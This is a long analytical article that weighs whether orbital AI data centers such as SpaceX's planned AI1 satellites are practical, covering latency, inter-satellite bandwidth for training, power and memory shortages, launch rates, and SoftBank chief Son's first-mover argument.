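Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the simplest way to cope with failed chips in orbit is to launch spares. If 5% of the chips fail each year, 77% still work after five years, so an operator who wants 72 working GPUs at that point has to launch about 93. At about $54,000 per GB200-generation GPU, the 21 spares would cost more than $1 million per satellite. Most operators would probably let the capacity shrink instead.

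A satellite can keep working after losing a few GPUs, but losing its power supply, pumps or network link makes the whole rack useless, so AI1 has spare pumping loops. In the University of Austin design, losing a panel removes only one kilowatt, and the software can route work around the failed panel.

Axiom Space, an American company developing a space station, argues that regular crewed and supply missions to a station could deliver repairs and upgrades to computers on board, according to Thummala and Falco. This could work for a small data center in one place, but no crew could visit a million satellites.

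### What Starcloud has tested in orbit

Starcloud's first satellite carried an Nvidia H100, which Nvidia said was 100 times as powerful as any GPU previously used in orbit. In December 2025, the satellite ran Google's small language model Gemma and trained another model with nanoGPT, a compact training program. *Space-CIM* lists this as a milestone for computing in space.

The flight showed that an ordinary AI chip can survive a launch and do useful work in a vacuum. But the satellite had to shed only about one kilowatt of heat, less than a hundredth of AI1's load, and its training run used a single GPU, so it did not test links between satellites. A year in orbit also could not prove that such chips last five years.

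Starcloud's later satellites should provide a better test of communication. In May 2026 the company signed a contract with SpaceX to put Starlink lasers on its next 25 satellites. The cloud company Crusoe plans to run its software on a Starcloud satellite due for launch in late 2026 and to rent out computing time from early 2027, which would show customers how often the satellite fails.

### Distance adds little delay

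Light covers 600 km in two milliseconds, so a signal takes four milliseconds to reach AI1 and return when the satellite is directly overhead. When the satellite is near the horizon, about 2,800 km away, the round trip takes 19 milliseconds.

The satellite will often be farther away than that. At noon, a user on the equator is a quarter of the way around the world from even the nearest satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit. The signal would have to travel about 11,000 km through other satellites, which takes 37 milliseconds each way, plus a little for each relay. A chatbot's answer usually takes several seconds to appear, so few users would notice another tenth of a second.

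Son's objection about delay is therefore weak for most inference, but stronger for work that needs an immediate reaction, such as controlling a machine.

Ordinary chatbot conversations also need very little bandwidth. At the speeds that the University of Austin team calculates for its panels, a satellite with AI1's power would produce about 33,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At four bytes per token, that is about one megabit per second, while Starlink's lasers carry up to 100,000 megabits per second. Long documents sent with users' questions would add to the traffic, and pictures and video would add much more.

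Links to the ground are slower and less reliable than links between satellites, because the laser must pass through moving air and cannot get through thick cloud. NASA's TBIRD satellite reached 200 gigabits per second from low orbit in 2023. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens of training text would take about 40 minutes to transmit, spread over several passes above a ground station. Large collections of video would take far longer, but sending text from the ground is not a major obstacle to training in orbit.

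### Why large training runs are different

Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each group training a model with a trillion parameters. Each rack or satellite holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After every step, it has a list of proposed changes to the parameters. All the copies must average their lists before continuing, which sends an enormous amount of data across the network.

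He measures a network by its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between one half of the machines and the other. On the ground, cables and switches give each rack many routes to all the others. In orbit, each satellite would point lasers at its neighbors, four in a flat grid or six in a cube. With Starlink's current lasers, the cube has about 2,900 times less bisection bandwidth than the ground network, and the flat grid almost 13,000 times less.

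The effect on training is smaller than that, because ground networks have capacity to spare. Van Berkel estimates that training performs about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. Multiplying the bandwidth by this number gives the highest speed the network allows. The table uses exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second:

| Network | Data between the halves, per second | Highest training speed | Compared with the ground |
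|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 28,800 terabytes | 2,000 exaflops (limited by the chips) | – |
| Flat grid, 100-gigabit lasers | 2.25 terabytes | 1.1 exaflops | 1,800 times slower |
| Cube, 100-gigabit lasers | 10 terabytes | 5 exaflops | 400 times slower |
| Flat grid, 10,000-gigabit lasers | 225 terabytes | 110 exaflops | 18 times slower |
| Cube, 10,000-gigabit lasers | 1,000 terabytes | 500 exaflops | 4 times slower |

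The last two rows use the link speed that Google wants for Suncatcher. Even at that speed, the chips, which are the most expensive part of the data center, would be idle at least three-quarters of the time.

Van Berkel calls his model crude, and in some respects it is too favorable to orbit. The usual methods of averaging on such a grid send the data across the middle more than once. Messages also need many hops, so they take 600 microseconds to cross the cube and 1,800 to cross the flat grid, compared with four on the ground. The satellites would have to keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams pointed at one another while flying a few hundred meters apart. Debris from one damaged satellite could also hit its neighbors.

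Bigger satellites would not solve the problem. If each had eight times the computing power, 1,000 satellites in a cube could replace the 8,000, but only 100 lines of satellites would cross the middle of the cube instead of 400. Van Berkel also considers adding a second layer of satellites that only relay data, as switches do on the ground.

Exchanging results less often may be a better option for orbit. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to the averaging step, but Google's team mentions research into training with less communication as a way to cope with network faults. If the satellites averaged their results only once every few hundred steps, traffic would fall a few hundredfold, and the cube's 400-fold handicap would mostly disappear. But the copies of the model would diverge between averages, so the model might learn less from each step. Van Berkel thinks competitive training of the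 largest models in orbit is unlikely even within ten years.

Google's example cluster is far smaller, with 81 satellites. If each were an AI1, the cluster would have just under 10 megawatts of computing power. The largest training runs already use tens of megawatts, but such a cluster could still train smaller models or adapt existing ones.

Starcloud's plans have moved in the same direction. It proposed training in orbit in its founding paper, but Dina reports that the $250 million it raised in August 2026 was for running inference there.

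### Which work suits orbit?

Inference suits orbit best when the whole model fits on one satellite. Van Berkel says a handful of racks can serve a trillion-parameter model to many users at once, and he considers fitting the work onto a single satellite a reasonable goal as chips improve. The slow links would then hardly matter, because the heavy traffic would stay inside the rack.

Continuous sunlight in orbit is as useful for inference as for training, and in training it would power thousands of chips that spend most of their time waiting for data. An industry survey by Vicinanza nevertheless argues that training suits orbit best because of this sunlight, while inference may stay on the ground. The University of Austin paper cites the survey but disagrees with it, and van Berkel's figures support the paper's position.

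Thummala and Falco offer a more general way to decide where to run each task. They first rule out any location that can't meet a fixed requirement, such as a maximum delay. They then score the remaining locations on measures such as reliability, energy and cost, weighting each measure by its importance.

In Thummala and Falco's training example, a data center on the ground scores 0.784 and a group of satellites 0.675. Splitting the work between the two does worst, at 0.352. They made up the inputs for illustration, so the scores are not measurements. The inputs favor orbit on cost, at $10 per unit of training compared with $12 on the ground. The ground scores higher even though the model leaves out the strongest argument against training in orbit, which is the limited bandwidth between satellites.

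Thummala and Falco's other example is a program that watches a spacecraft's data for signs of an intruder and has to react within 250 milliseconds. With the delays they assume, neither kind of computer on the ground could respond in time. An orbital data center scores 0.745 and the spacecraft's own computer 0.742, which is effectively a tie. The spacecraft's computer was ahead until they deducted points for missing data. They deducted more from it than from the orbital data center, although their table gives the same eight measurements for both.

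The example is still useful because the data is collected in space. A satellite that photographs the Earth can produce far more data than it can send down. A computer in orbit could search the pictures for ships or fires and send only what it finds. *Space-CIM* predicts that this kind of work will come first and data centers for customers on the ground later. Processing satellite data is probably the most natural use of a computer in orbit, but it would need only a tiny fraction of the capacity SpaceX is planning.

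For customers on the ground, orbital computing is well suited to jobs that can wait, such as summarizing a large archive overnight. If a satellite fails halfway through, another can restart the job. Confidential work may be harder to place in orbit. Thummala and Falco point out that export controls, rules about where data may be processed, or the lack of a secure way to manage encryption keys can rule out a location. A government agency that must keep its records inside the country might be unable to use a satellite, whatever the price.

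## Would orbit relieve the shortage of computing power?

In late 2026 many buyers still cannot get all the computing power they want, but orbit could relieve only part of the shortage. A satellite needs the same scarce chips and memory as a data center on the ground, but it can supply electricity and a place to put the computers. These are worth far more than Son's 7% figure implies, because chips earn nothing without power. But companies can also get power on the ground without waiting for the grid, and at today's launch prices that costs much less than going to orbit.

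### Is computing power really scarce?

At the June meeting, Miyakawa told shareholders that the computing capacity at SoftBank Corp.'s site in Sakai, near Osaka, had already sold out. Many customers were also asking about a second site still under construction, according to SoftBank's transcript. Miyakawa had a reason to sound confident, since shareholders kept asking why the share price was so low, but rental prices elsewhere support his account.

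Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and rents would normally fall as newer chips arrive. But Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, one of these companies, raised its rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026. In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for its Hopper chips, which date from 2022, at twice the original price. Rents for the much newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Both figures come from DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a summary of the earnings call. The summary was machine-written, and Nvidia benefits when buyers think its chips are scarce.

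There is also evidence against a shortage. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November. Some of it may be capacity that Chinese companies can no longer rent, because Nvidia now requires new cloud contracts abroad to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers, according to DoNews.

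In the week to 28 November, the B300's rent fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose. Customers would probably have abandoned these older chips first in a general glut, so the shortage seems to have eased for some chips but not ended.

All these prices are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

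### How much electricity do data centers use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, updated its forecast for data centers in 2026. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh), up 17% from the year before. Use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the total at 448 terawatt-hours, which is more than Saudi Arabia consumes.

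The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with AI-focused use tripling. Its broader annual report, the *World Energy Outlook*, came out in November 2026. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* that the report's main scenarios changed little from the previous year despite a severe energy crisis in the Middle East.

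The increase from 2025 is only about half of that 3%, and the world can generate it. But supplying it is difficult because data centers need the power in a few places and within a year or two. American electricity use will grow by more than 420 terawatt-hours over five years, with data centers a main cause, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. American utilities were used to much slower growth.

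The million AI1 satellites in SpaceX's plan would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours if they ran all year, more than the IEA expects all data centers on Earth to use in 2030.

### What is holding up new data centers?

The IEA's estimates of waiting times show which parts of the shortage orbit could relieve:

| What is scarce | Typical wait | Would orbit shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | About two years to bring a new factory into operation | No |
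| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | No |
| Grid connections | Up to five to ten years in many places | Yes |
| Gas turbines | About five years | Yes |
| Transformers | Two to three years | Yes |
| Permits and local consent | Varies widely | Partly |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside a GPU and feeds it data. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks shrank from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. SoftBank is developing its own memory chip for 2029, and Miyakawa said at the meeting that many customers were asking to have it sooner because of the shortage.

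Until the end of 2027, factories can make enough of this memory for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Satellites would have to share that supply with data centers on the ground. The 100 gigawatts a year that Musk wants to launch would take four times the world's output.

Putting data centers in orbit would relieve the shortage only to the extent that electricity or land is a tighter limit than the supply of chips. As long as memory is the limit, every rack sent into orbit leaves one fewer on the ground. But if chips are available and power is not, a rack that would have waited in a warehouse for a grid connection could start work in orbit, adding to the world's computing power.

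The long queues for grid connections suggest that electricity is often what limits computing power. In Texas, large customers, mostly data centers, had requested 63 gigawatts of connections by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

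Developers will never build many of the projects in these queues, so the actual need is smaller than the total requested. But a grid operator has to study each request before it can tell which are serious, so speculative projects still delay the others.

A data center that generates its own power still has to wait for gas turbines. Orders for them jumped by 70% in 2025, and the leading manufacturers can build only 50 to 60 gigawatts a year. Nearly 60% of the orders came from outside the United States, and few of those were for data centers, so demand could stay high even if the AI boom slowed.

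Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data center projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. People in Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, protested in February 2026 about the centers' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Satellites avoid this kind of opposition but still need licenses.

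### What is an earlier start worth?

Son's 7% figure concerns the price of electricity, but supporters of orbital data centers care more about whether they can get it at all. His own company, SoftBank, warned in a video promoting its new batteries at the June meeting that power for AI would run short worldwide.

A data center's income shows how much more availability matters than price. Take the one-gigawatt site from Epoch AI's model, with 8,000 racks of 72 GPUs each, and suppose that customers rent the GPUs for 70% of the hours in a year:

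8,000 × 72 × 8,760 h × 0.7 ≈ 3.5 billion GPU-hours.

The site costs $8.5 billion a year in total, of which $590 million is electricity. Its income depends on the rent:

| Rent per GPU-hour | Income per year | Profit after all costs | Extra it could pay per kWh for five years to start a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.52 (B200, November) | $33.6 billion | $25.1 billion | 85 cents |
| $4.76 (half of that) | $16.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 28 cents |
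| $2.74 (H100 deals, October) | $9.7 billion | $1.2 billion | 4 cents |

The last column shows how much more the site could pay per kWh if it spent one extra year of profit on power. The figure is that profit, spread over five years with Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.24, divided by the 7.1 billion kWh the site uses each year.

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because a customer who rents thousands of GPUs for years pays less than the hourly price. At that rent, the site earns enough in 13 days to cover its electricity bill for the year. Its operator could pay 36 cents per kWh for five years, more than four times the normal price, in order to start a year sooner and be no worse off.

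The delay costs even more if the operator has already bought the chips, because they lose value even while idle. A year without power then costs the full year's income minus the electricity bill, or about $16 billion in the middle row.

This is the best reply to Son, and it can be weighed against the cost of orbit. Eight thousand AI1s would carry as many GPUs as the site on the ground. By the earlier estimates, they would cost about $7 billion more than that site at a launch price of $500 per kg, $24 billion more at $1,500 and $54 billion more at the Falcon 9's $3,250.

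At the middle rent, starting a year sooner would therefore cover the cost of going to orbit if launch cost $500 per kg, but not if it cost $1,500. At the Falcon 9's price, an orbital data center would have to start more than two years sooner to cover the cost, even if the operator could charge $9.52 an hour.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, rents are high because computing power is scarce, and they would fall if a great deal of new capacity opened, in orbit or anywhere else. An operator who expects rent of $2.74 an hour can justify spending only $1.2 billion to start early. Second, the year's profit is the value of getting power sooner from any source, so it counts in favor of orbit only if nothing on the ground is as quick.

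### Could companies get power sooner on the ground?

The most popular alternative in the United States is to burn gas at the data center. xAI installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in Tennessee so it could start before the grid could supply it, and scaled them down after it received a 150-megawatt connection.

On-site gas costs more than grid power because turbines break down and need maintenance. A one-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to keep running, according to the IEA. If each turbine is available 85% of the time, the power costs about 18 to 22 cents per kWh in the United States. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, reliable on-site power costs 19 to 30 cents.

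At 20 cents, the electricity bill for Epoch AI's site would rise from $590 million to $1.4 billion a year, which would raise the site's total cost by about 10%. That price is well below the 36 cents the operator could afford in the middle row.

The wait is a bigger problem than the price. A company that has already secured turbines can move quickly, but one that orders a large turbine now may not receive it until about 2031. Satellite images show that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centers at scale. War in the Middle East has also disrupted gas supplies and made generation more expensive in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026).

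Even so, the IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. After allowing for spare turbines, that would supply about 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centers. SpaceX's license requires it to have 100,000 satellites working by November 2035, or 12 gigawatts if they are all AI1s. Gas alone could relieve the shortage by a similar amount five years earlier.

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue. Epoch AI's site uses 0.81 gigawatts on average. At the 24% yield of a typical American solar farm, supplying that power takes 3.4 gigawatts of panels, or perhaps 5 gigawatts with a margin for winter and losses. Sixteen hours of storage would require about 13 gigawatt-hours of batteries.

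If the panels cost $1,200 per kilowatt installed and the batteries cost $200 per kWh, the total is $8.6 billion. With Epoch AI's factor for long-lived buildings, this comes to about 16 cents per kWh, a little less than on-site gas. The site would still need generators for long cloudy spells. The panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometers, which would fit in a desert but not on the outskirts of most cities.

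A solar farm usually takes a year or two to build once it has its permits, and one that stays off the grid doesn't have to wait for a connection. An off-grid farm would be the closest equivalent on the ground to what SpaceX proposes. Extra panels and batteries can make up for sunlight that is weaker and less regular than in orbit, at a price an AI data center can afford. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, and one operator recently signed a contract for a battery that would hold four times as much energy as the previous record-holder.

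Some grid operators offer a cheaper option, which is to connect a data center sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. At those times, the data center can run on its batteries or generators for a few hours, or postpone work that isn't urgent. The large sites in one American study used only about 75% of their grid connections' capacity on average, so there is often some slack.

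A company can also build abroad. Developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts of data centers in the Middle East and more than 6 in Southeast Asia, and India introduced new tax incentives in 2026. Industrial electricity in the European Union costs about 15 cents per kWh on average. At that price, Epoch AI's site would cost only about 6% more to run than in the United States.

Moving abroad does not guarantee an early start. Britain has its own queue, Singapore is offering only 200 megawatts of new capacity, and the protests in Johor show that there is local opposition outside America too. War is also a danger in the Middle East, and the IEA reports that data centers in conflict zones have been attacked. Some customers cannot use a foreign site because of laws on where they may keep their data, and those laws might also rule out a satellite.

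Orbit looks better against these alternatives than against cheap grid power. AI1 broke even at a launch price of about $110 per kg in the earlier comparison, which used a grid price of 8.34 cents per kWh. It would break even at roughly $300 to $400 per kg against a ground site paying 20 cents per kWh for gas power, depending on the computers' average power draw. That is still far below what a Falcon 9 customer pays, but well above the $60 per kg that Google's team thinks a Starship launch could cost SpaceX after ten flights.

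The value of orbital power also depends on the year. Until the end of 2027, the shortage of memory will probably limit how many AI servers anyone can install, on Earth or in orbit. After that, chips may become easier to get while the queues for turbines and grid connections remain long. The IEA expects those bottlenecks to ease gradually after 2030. Orbital data centers would therefore be most useful between about 2028 and the early 2030s. SpaceX does not expect to launch its first AI1 before the second half of 2027.

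## Would orbital computing come too late to matter?

Musk hopes to launch the first AI1 satellite in the third quarter of 2027. Son expects large-scale results in orbit to take ten years or more, and he thinks the contest in AI will be nearly settled by then. Both timelines could be right, because a single satellite would provide only a small amount of computing.

Launch rates suggest that orbital data centers could reach one gigawatt of capacity in the early 2030s and ten gigawatts in the second half of that decade at best. Son's estimate is therefore about right, but there is less support for his belief that whoever builds first will win.

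### SpaceX's changing schedule

In its S-1, filed on 20 May 2026, SpaceX said it expected to deploy orbital data centers "as early as 2028". It also said the program relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist" (Ehsan, 2026, *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*).

Musk brought the date forward after SpaceX went public. He began to say "next year" when the company released its first earnings report, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克加速太空数据中心布局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. On 24 August he wrote on X that the first Nvidia system would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, also gave 2027 for the first satellites at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. By 7 November Musk was aiming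 for the third quarter of 2027 and "massive scale by 2029", according to *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026).

Neither "significant" nor "massive" comes with a number, so Musk could claim to have met either target with a few hundred satellites or many thousands.

Musk's record on dates is mixed. On 28 September 2019, he said he wanted to try to reach orbit with Starship in less than six months. It first reached orbit exactly seven years later, on 28 September 2026. That gap slightly overstates the delay, because Starship had flown at close to orbital speed since March 2024 and SpaceX had deliberately kept it just short of orbit. In 2011 Musk said the Falcon Heavy would fly in 2013, and it first flew in 2018.

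Starlink kept much closer to its schedule. In January 2015 Musk said a first version would be working in about five years, and SpaceX opened a public trial in October 2020. Starlink is the closest precedent for Starmind, since it also depended on building satellites in large numbers. But SpaceX launched Starlink on a rocket that already worked, while Starmind depends on Starship. If Starmind slips by five years, as the Falcon Heavy did, it will reach "significant scale" in 2033.

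### What Starship has done so far

SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times since 2023. The current version, V3, first flew on 22 May 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). SpaceX could not fly again until the FAA closed its investigation of a mishap on that flight (Aviation Week, 2026, *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16*). The next flight, on 24 July, released working Starlink satellites but was suborbital (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*).

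The September and November flights each put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit. If all 52 had been AI1s, they would have added about 6 megawatts of computing power.

In November SpaceX also recovered the upper stage from orbit for the first time. The stage circled the Earth 14 times in 22.5 hours before mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. The booster, the rocket's first stage, ditched in the sea after an alarm in its fuel system, according to Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. SpaceX caught three boosters of an older version and flew two of them again, but it has yet to recover one of the newer V3 boosters, according to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*.

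Reuse affects both price and speed. The low launch costs in Google's estimate depend on SpaceX flying each part ten or a hundred times. SpaceX has not yet reused an upper stage, whose heat shield has to survive reentry well enough to fly again without long repairs.

Starship flights are getting closer together. The gaps between V3 launches have been 63, 66 and 46 days, and SpaceX plans the next one for 16 December at the earliest. That 33-day gap would be the shortest yet, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). At that pace, Starship would fly 11 times a year.

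### How many launches would it take?

The number of launches depends on how much computing each ton of satellite supports and how many tons each rocket carries:

launches = power ÷ (power per ton × tons per launch)

For 100 gigawatts, at AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton and 100 tons per launch, that gives

100,000,000 kW ÷ (70 kW × 100) ≈ 14,300 launches.

To add that much every year, as Musk wants, SpaceX would have to launch a Starship every 37 minutes. In 2023, SpaceX's Falcon rockets set what was then a world record for one year, with 96 flights. They carried about 1,200 tons, less than a thousandth of what those satellites would weigh.

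Canales calculates that SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year at three sites. The total matches the limits in three government environmental reviews: 25 launches at Starbase in Texas, 44 at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida and 76 at neighboring Cape Canaveral. The FAA conducted the first two reviews and the Department of the Air Force the third. SpaceX also needs a launch license from the FAA.

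The table shows how long various goals would take if SpaceX used all 145 launches for AI1s and every satellite lasted indefinitely:

| Goal | Weight | Launches | Years at 145 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 14,300 tons | 143 | 1 |
| 10 gigawatts | 143,000 tons | 1,430 | 10 |
| 100,000 satellites (the license's 2035 deadline) | 210,000 tons | 2,100 | 14 |
| 100 gigawatts | 1.4 million tons | 14,300 | 99 |
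| 1 million satellites | 2.1 million tons | 21,000 | 145 |

These gigawatts are peak power. Measured by average power, each one would take a quarter more launches.

An AI1 satellite will probably last about five years. At 145 launches a year, the fleet would stop growing at about five gigawatts, because from the sixth year every new satellite would replace an old one. According to Ehsan, Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX would need 550 replacement satellites a day to maintain the full constellation. That matches replacing a million satellites every five years, or 200,000 a year. At 2.1 tons each, the replacements would require 11 or 12 Starship launches a day.

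SpaceX could improve on these numbers. If Starship carried 200 tons, as Google's researchers assume for a future version, and the satellites reached Musk's original 100 kilowatts per ton, the same 145 launches would carry almost three gigawatts a year. Regulators can also raise the launch limits, as the FAA did in Texas in 2025, from 5 a year to 25. SpaceX has also announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana, where it hopes to start building in 2027 and launching as early as 2029. Musk wants to spread the thousands of launches a year over at least three sites, in Texas, Florida and Louisiana, according to Marcia Smith's *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (2026).

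For now, though, SpaceX is limited by how often it can launch, not by permission. Flying 145 times a year would be 13 times the fastest pace it has planned so far. Starship is also needed for other missions. The new Starlink satellites are too big for a Falcon, and NASA is counting on a version of Starship to land astronauts on the Moon from 2028. That version has to refuel in orbit, which SpaceX hasn't demonstrated and which would take additional launches. CCS Insight's *The Bottleneck Holding Back Satellite Companies* describes launch capacity as a major problem for SpaceX as well as its competitors.

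In October Musk said SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts of computing on land in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That is ten times what 145 Starships could lift in a year. Musk may miss that target as well, but like Son he is relying on data centers on the ground for the next few years.

### When could orbit reach a large scale?

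Starlink's growth offers another way to estimate the date. SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites in May 2019 and passed 10,000 in March 2026, almost seven years later. If Starmind begins in late 2027 and grows as fast, it will have 10,000 satellites in the second half of 2034. They would use 1.2 gigawatts on average, or about 1% of what American data centers alone could need by 2035.

Starmind could grow faster, because a Starship can carry far more than a Falcon 9. But the AI1 satellites are heavier than the Starlinks that made up most of those 10,000, and Starlink launched on a mature rocket from the start.

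Son did not define "large-scale", but ten gigawatts, about a tenth of the estimated American need, is a reasonable threshold. If the satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to launch two gigawatts a year to keep ten in orbit, which would take about 290 Starship launches annually. That is three times as many launches as the Falcon rockets made in 2023, 13 years after the first Falcon 9 flight. To have ten gigawatts working by the end of 2036, Starship would have to average that rate from 2032 onward. SpaceX might manage this, but only if everything goes well.

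People who would profit from an earlier date have predicted similar timelines. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos predicted gigawatt data centers in space within 10 to 20 years. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said soon afterward that they would seem a normal way to build data centers in "a decade or so". BCG's market forecast is for 2040. According to Griessel, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also questioned whether Starmind could provide meaningful capacity. But Altman is not a neutral judge, because OpenAI competes with Musk's xAI and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's main investors.

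Bezos's and Pichai's views support Son's case more strongly than Altman's do, because both men run or own companies with plans for orbital computing. If they believed it would be important by 2029, they would have good reason to say so.

### A few years or ten-odd years?

The English reports have Son saying that the next few years will decide the contest. If so, his argument hardly depends on the internet comparison or any theory about who wins. Suppose the decisive period ends in 2029. Even if Musk keeps to his schedule and Starship flies 145 times that year carrying only AI1s, it would add about one gigawatt that year. Memory makers can already supply enough memory for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, so orbital computing would hardly affect the contest.

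The ten-odd years in the transcript end between about 2036 and 2040. SpaceX's dates fall well within that period, even if they slip by five years. Starmind could then have several gigawatts in orbit before the contest was decided. Son would have to argue that this was too little to change the outcome, which is likely true for most of the period but much less certain toward the end.

The answer also depends on when the ten-odd years begin. Son spoke of the ten-odd years ahead, but he compared them with the internet's first ten-odd years, and the AI boom was already more than three years old when he spoke. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the period ends between about 2033 and 2036. That leaves little time for orbital data centers to matter, so Son's comparison with the internet supports his case better than his own dates do.

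### Did the internet's first ten years decide its winners?

The commercial internet took off in 1995, when Amazon opened its shop and Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, went public. By 2006 most of the companies that dominate it today existed. But many of them had displaced an earlier leader:

| Market | Early company | Later leader | Later leader's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookselling | Book Stacks Unlimited | Amazon | 1995 |
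| Web search | AltaVista | Google | 1998 |
| Social networks | Friendster, then MySpace | Facebook | 2004 |
| Data center services | Exodus Communications | Amazon Web Services | 2006 |
| Browsers | Netscape | Google Chrome | 2008 |

Son is roughly right about how long it took for the internet's winners to emerge. His proverb about moving first fits that history much less well, since Google was late to search and Facebook was late to social networks. Anyone picking the winners after three years would probably have chosen Yahoo, AOL and Netscape.

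Exodus, a leading data center operator during the dot-com boom, went bankrupt in 2001. It is the most uncomfortable example for Son because he was arguing for building data centers early. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cable around the world, went bankrupt in 2002. Both had borrowed heavily to build capacity before enough customers arrived, and later companies made fortunes from the traffic.

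Demand is stronger this time, as the rising rents for old chips show. But an early builder of AI data centers has equipment that ages faster than Global Crossing's did. Fiber laid in 2000 can still carry data today, while a GPU bought in 2026 will be old by 2031. Only the building, the land and the grid connection last.

### What research says about moving first

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard theory in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A company that moves first can gain a technological lead, take scarce assets before its rivals do, or win customers who then find it expensive or difficult to switch. Later entrants can copy what worked, avoid the pioneer's mistakes and start with newer technology.

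Son's case is strongest for scarce assets such as grid connections and gas turbines. The waits for these are so long that a company that secures them now has something its rivals can't quickly buy. Customers are harder to lock in, because a company that rents computing can usually move its model to another data center when the contract ends.

Son applied his proverb only to data centers on the ground, but the same theory supports Musk's plan for orbit. Dawn-dusk orbits are limited, and SpaceX owns the rocket and has the only American license for a constellation of data centers. If moving first wins, SpaceX has a good reason to start launching before orbital data centers are profitable.

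In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested how pioneers fare. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers had large advantages, but they mostly questioned surviving companies, some of which wrongly described themselves as pioneers. Using articles and records from the time for 50 product categories, Golder and Tellis found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers had an average market share of only 10%. The companies that led during a market's early growth did far better, despite entering an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

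Most of these categories were consumer goods, so the percentages don't transfer directly to data centers, but the study suggests that the time to be strong is when a market starts growing quickly. AI computing is doing that now on the ground, but not in orbit. This is a better argument for Son's decision than the one he gave. SoftBank can build on the ground during the boom, let SpaceX pay for the early mistakes in space, and buy or rent orbital capacity later if it works.

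Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argue in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that an early lead lasts longest when technology and demand change slowly. When both change quickly, a pioneer may profit for a while but is very unlikely to stay ahead. In 2026, both are clearly changing quickly in AI.

### Does faster AI make waiting more costly?

AI could be an exception to that rule if a lead in it compounds. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If the models take over most of that research, a company with more computing power could improve its models faster, use the better models to speed up its research further, and pull so far ahead that nobody catches up. The decisive period might then be shorter than ten years, and computing power available in 2028 would be worth far more than the same amount in 2036. This is the strongest argument for Son's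 haste, and it would rule out orbital data centers even if Starmind were only a few years late.

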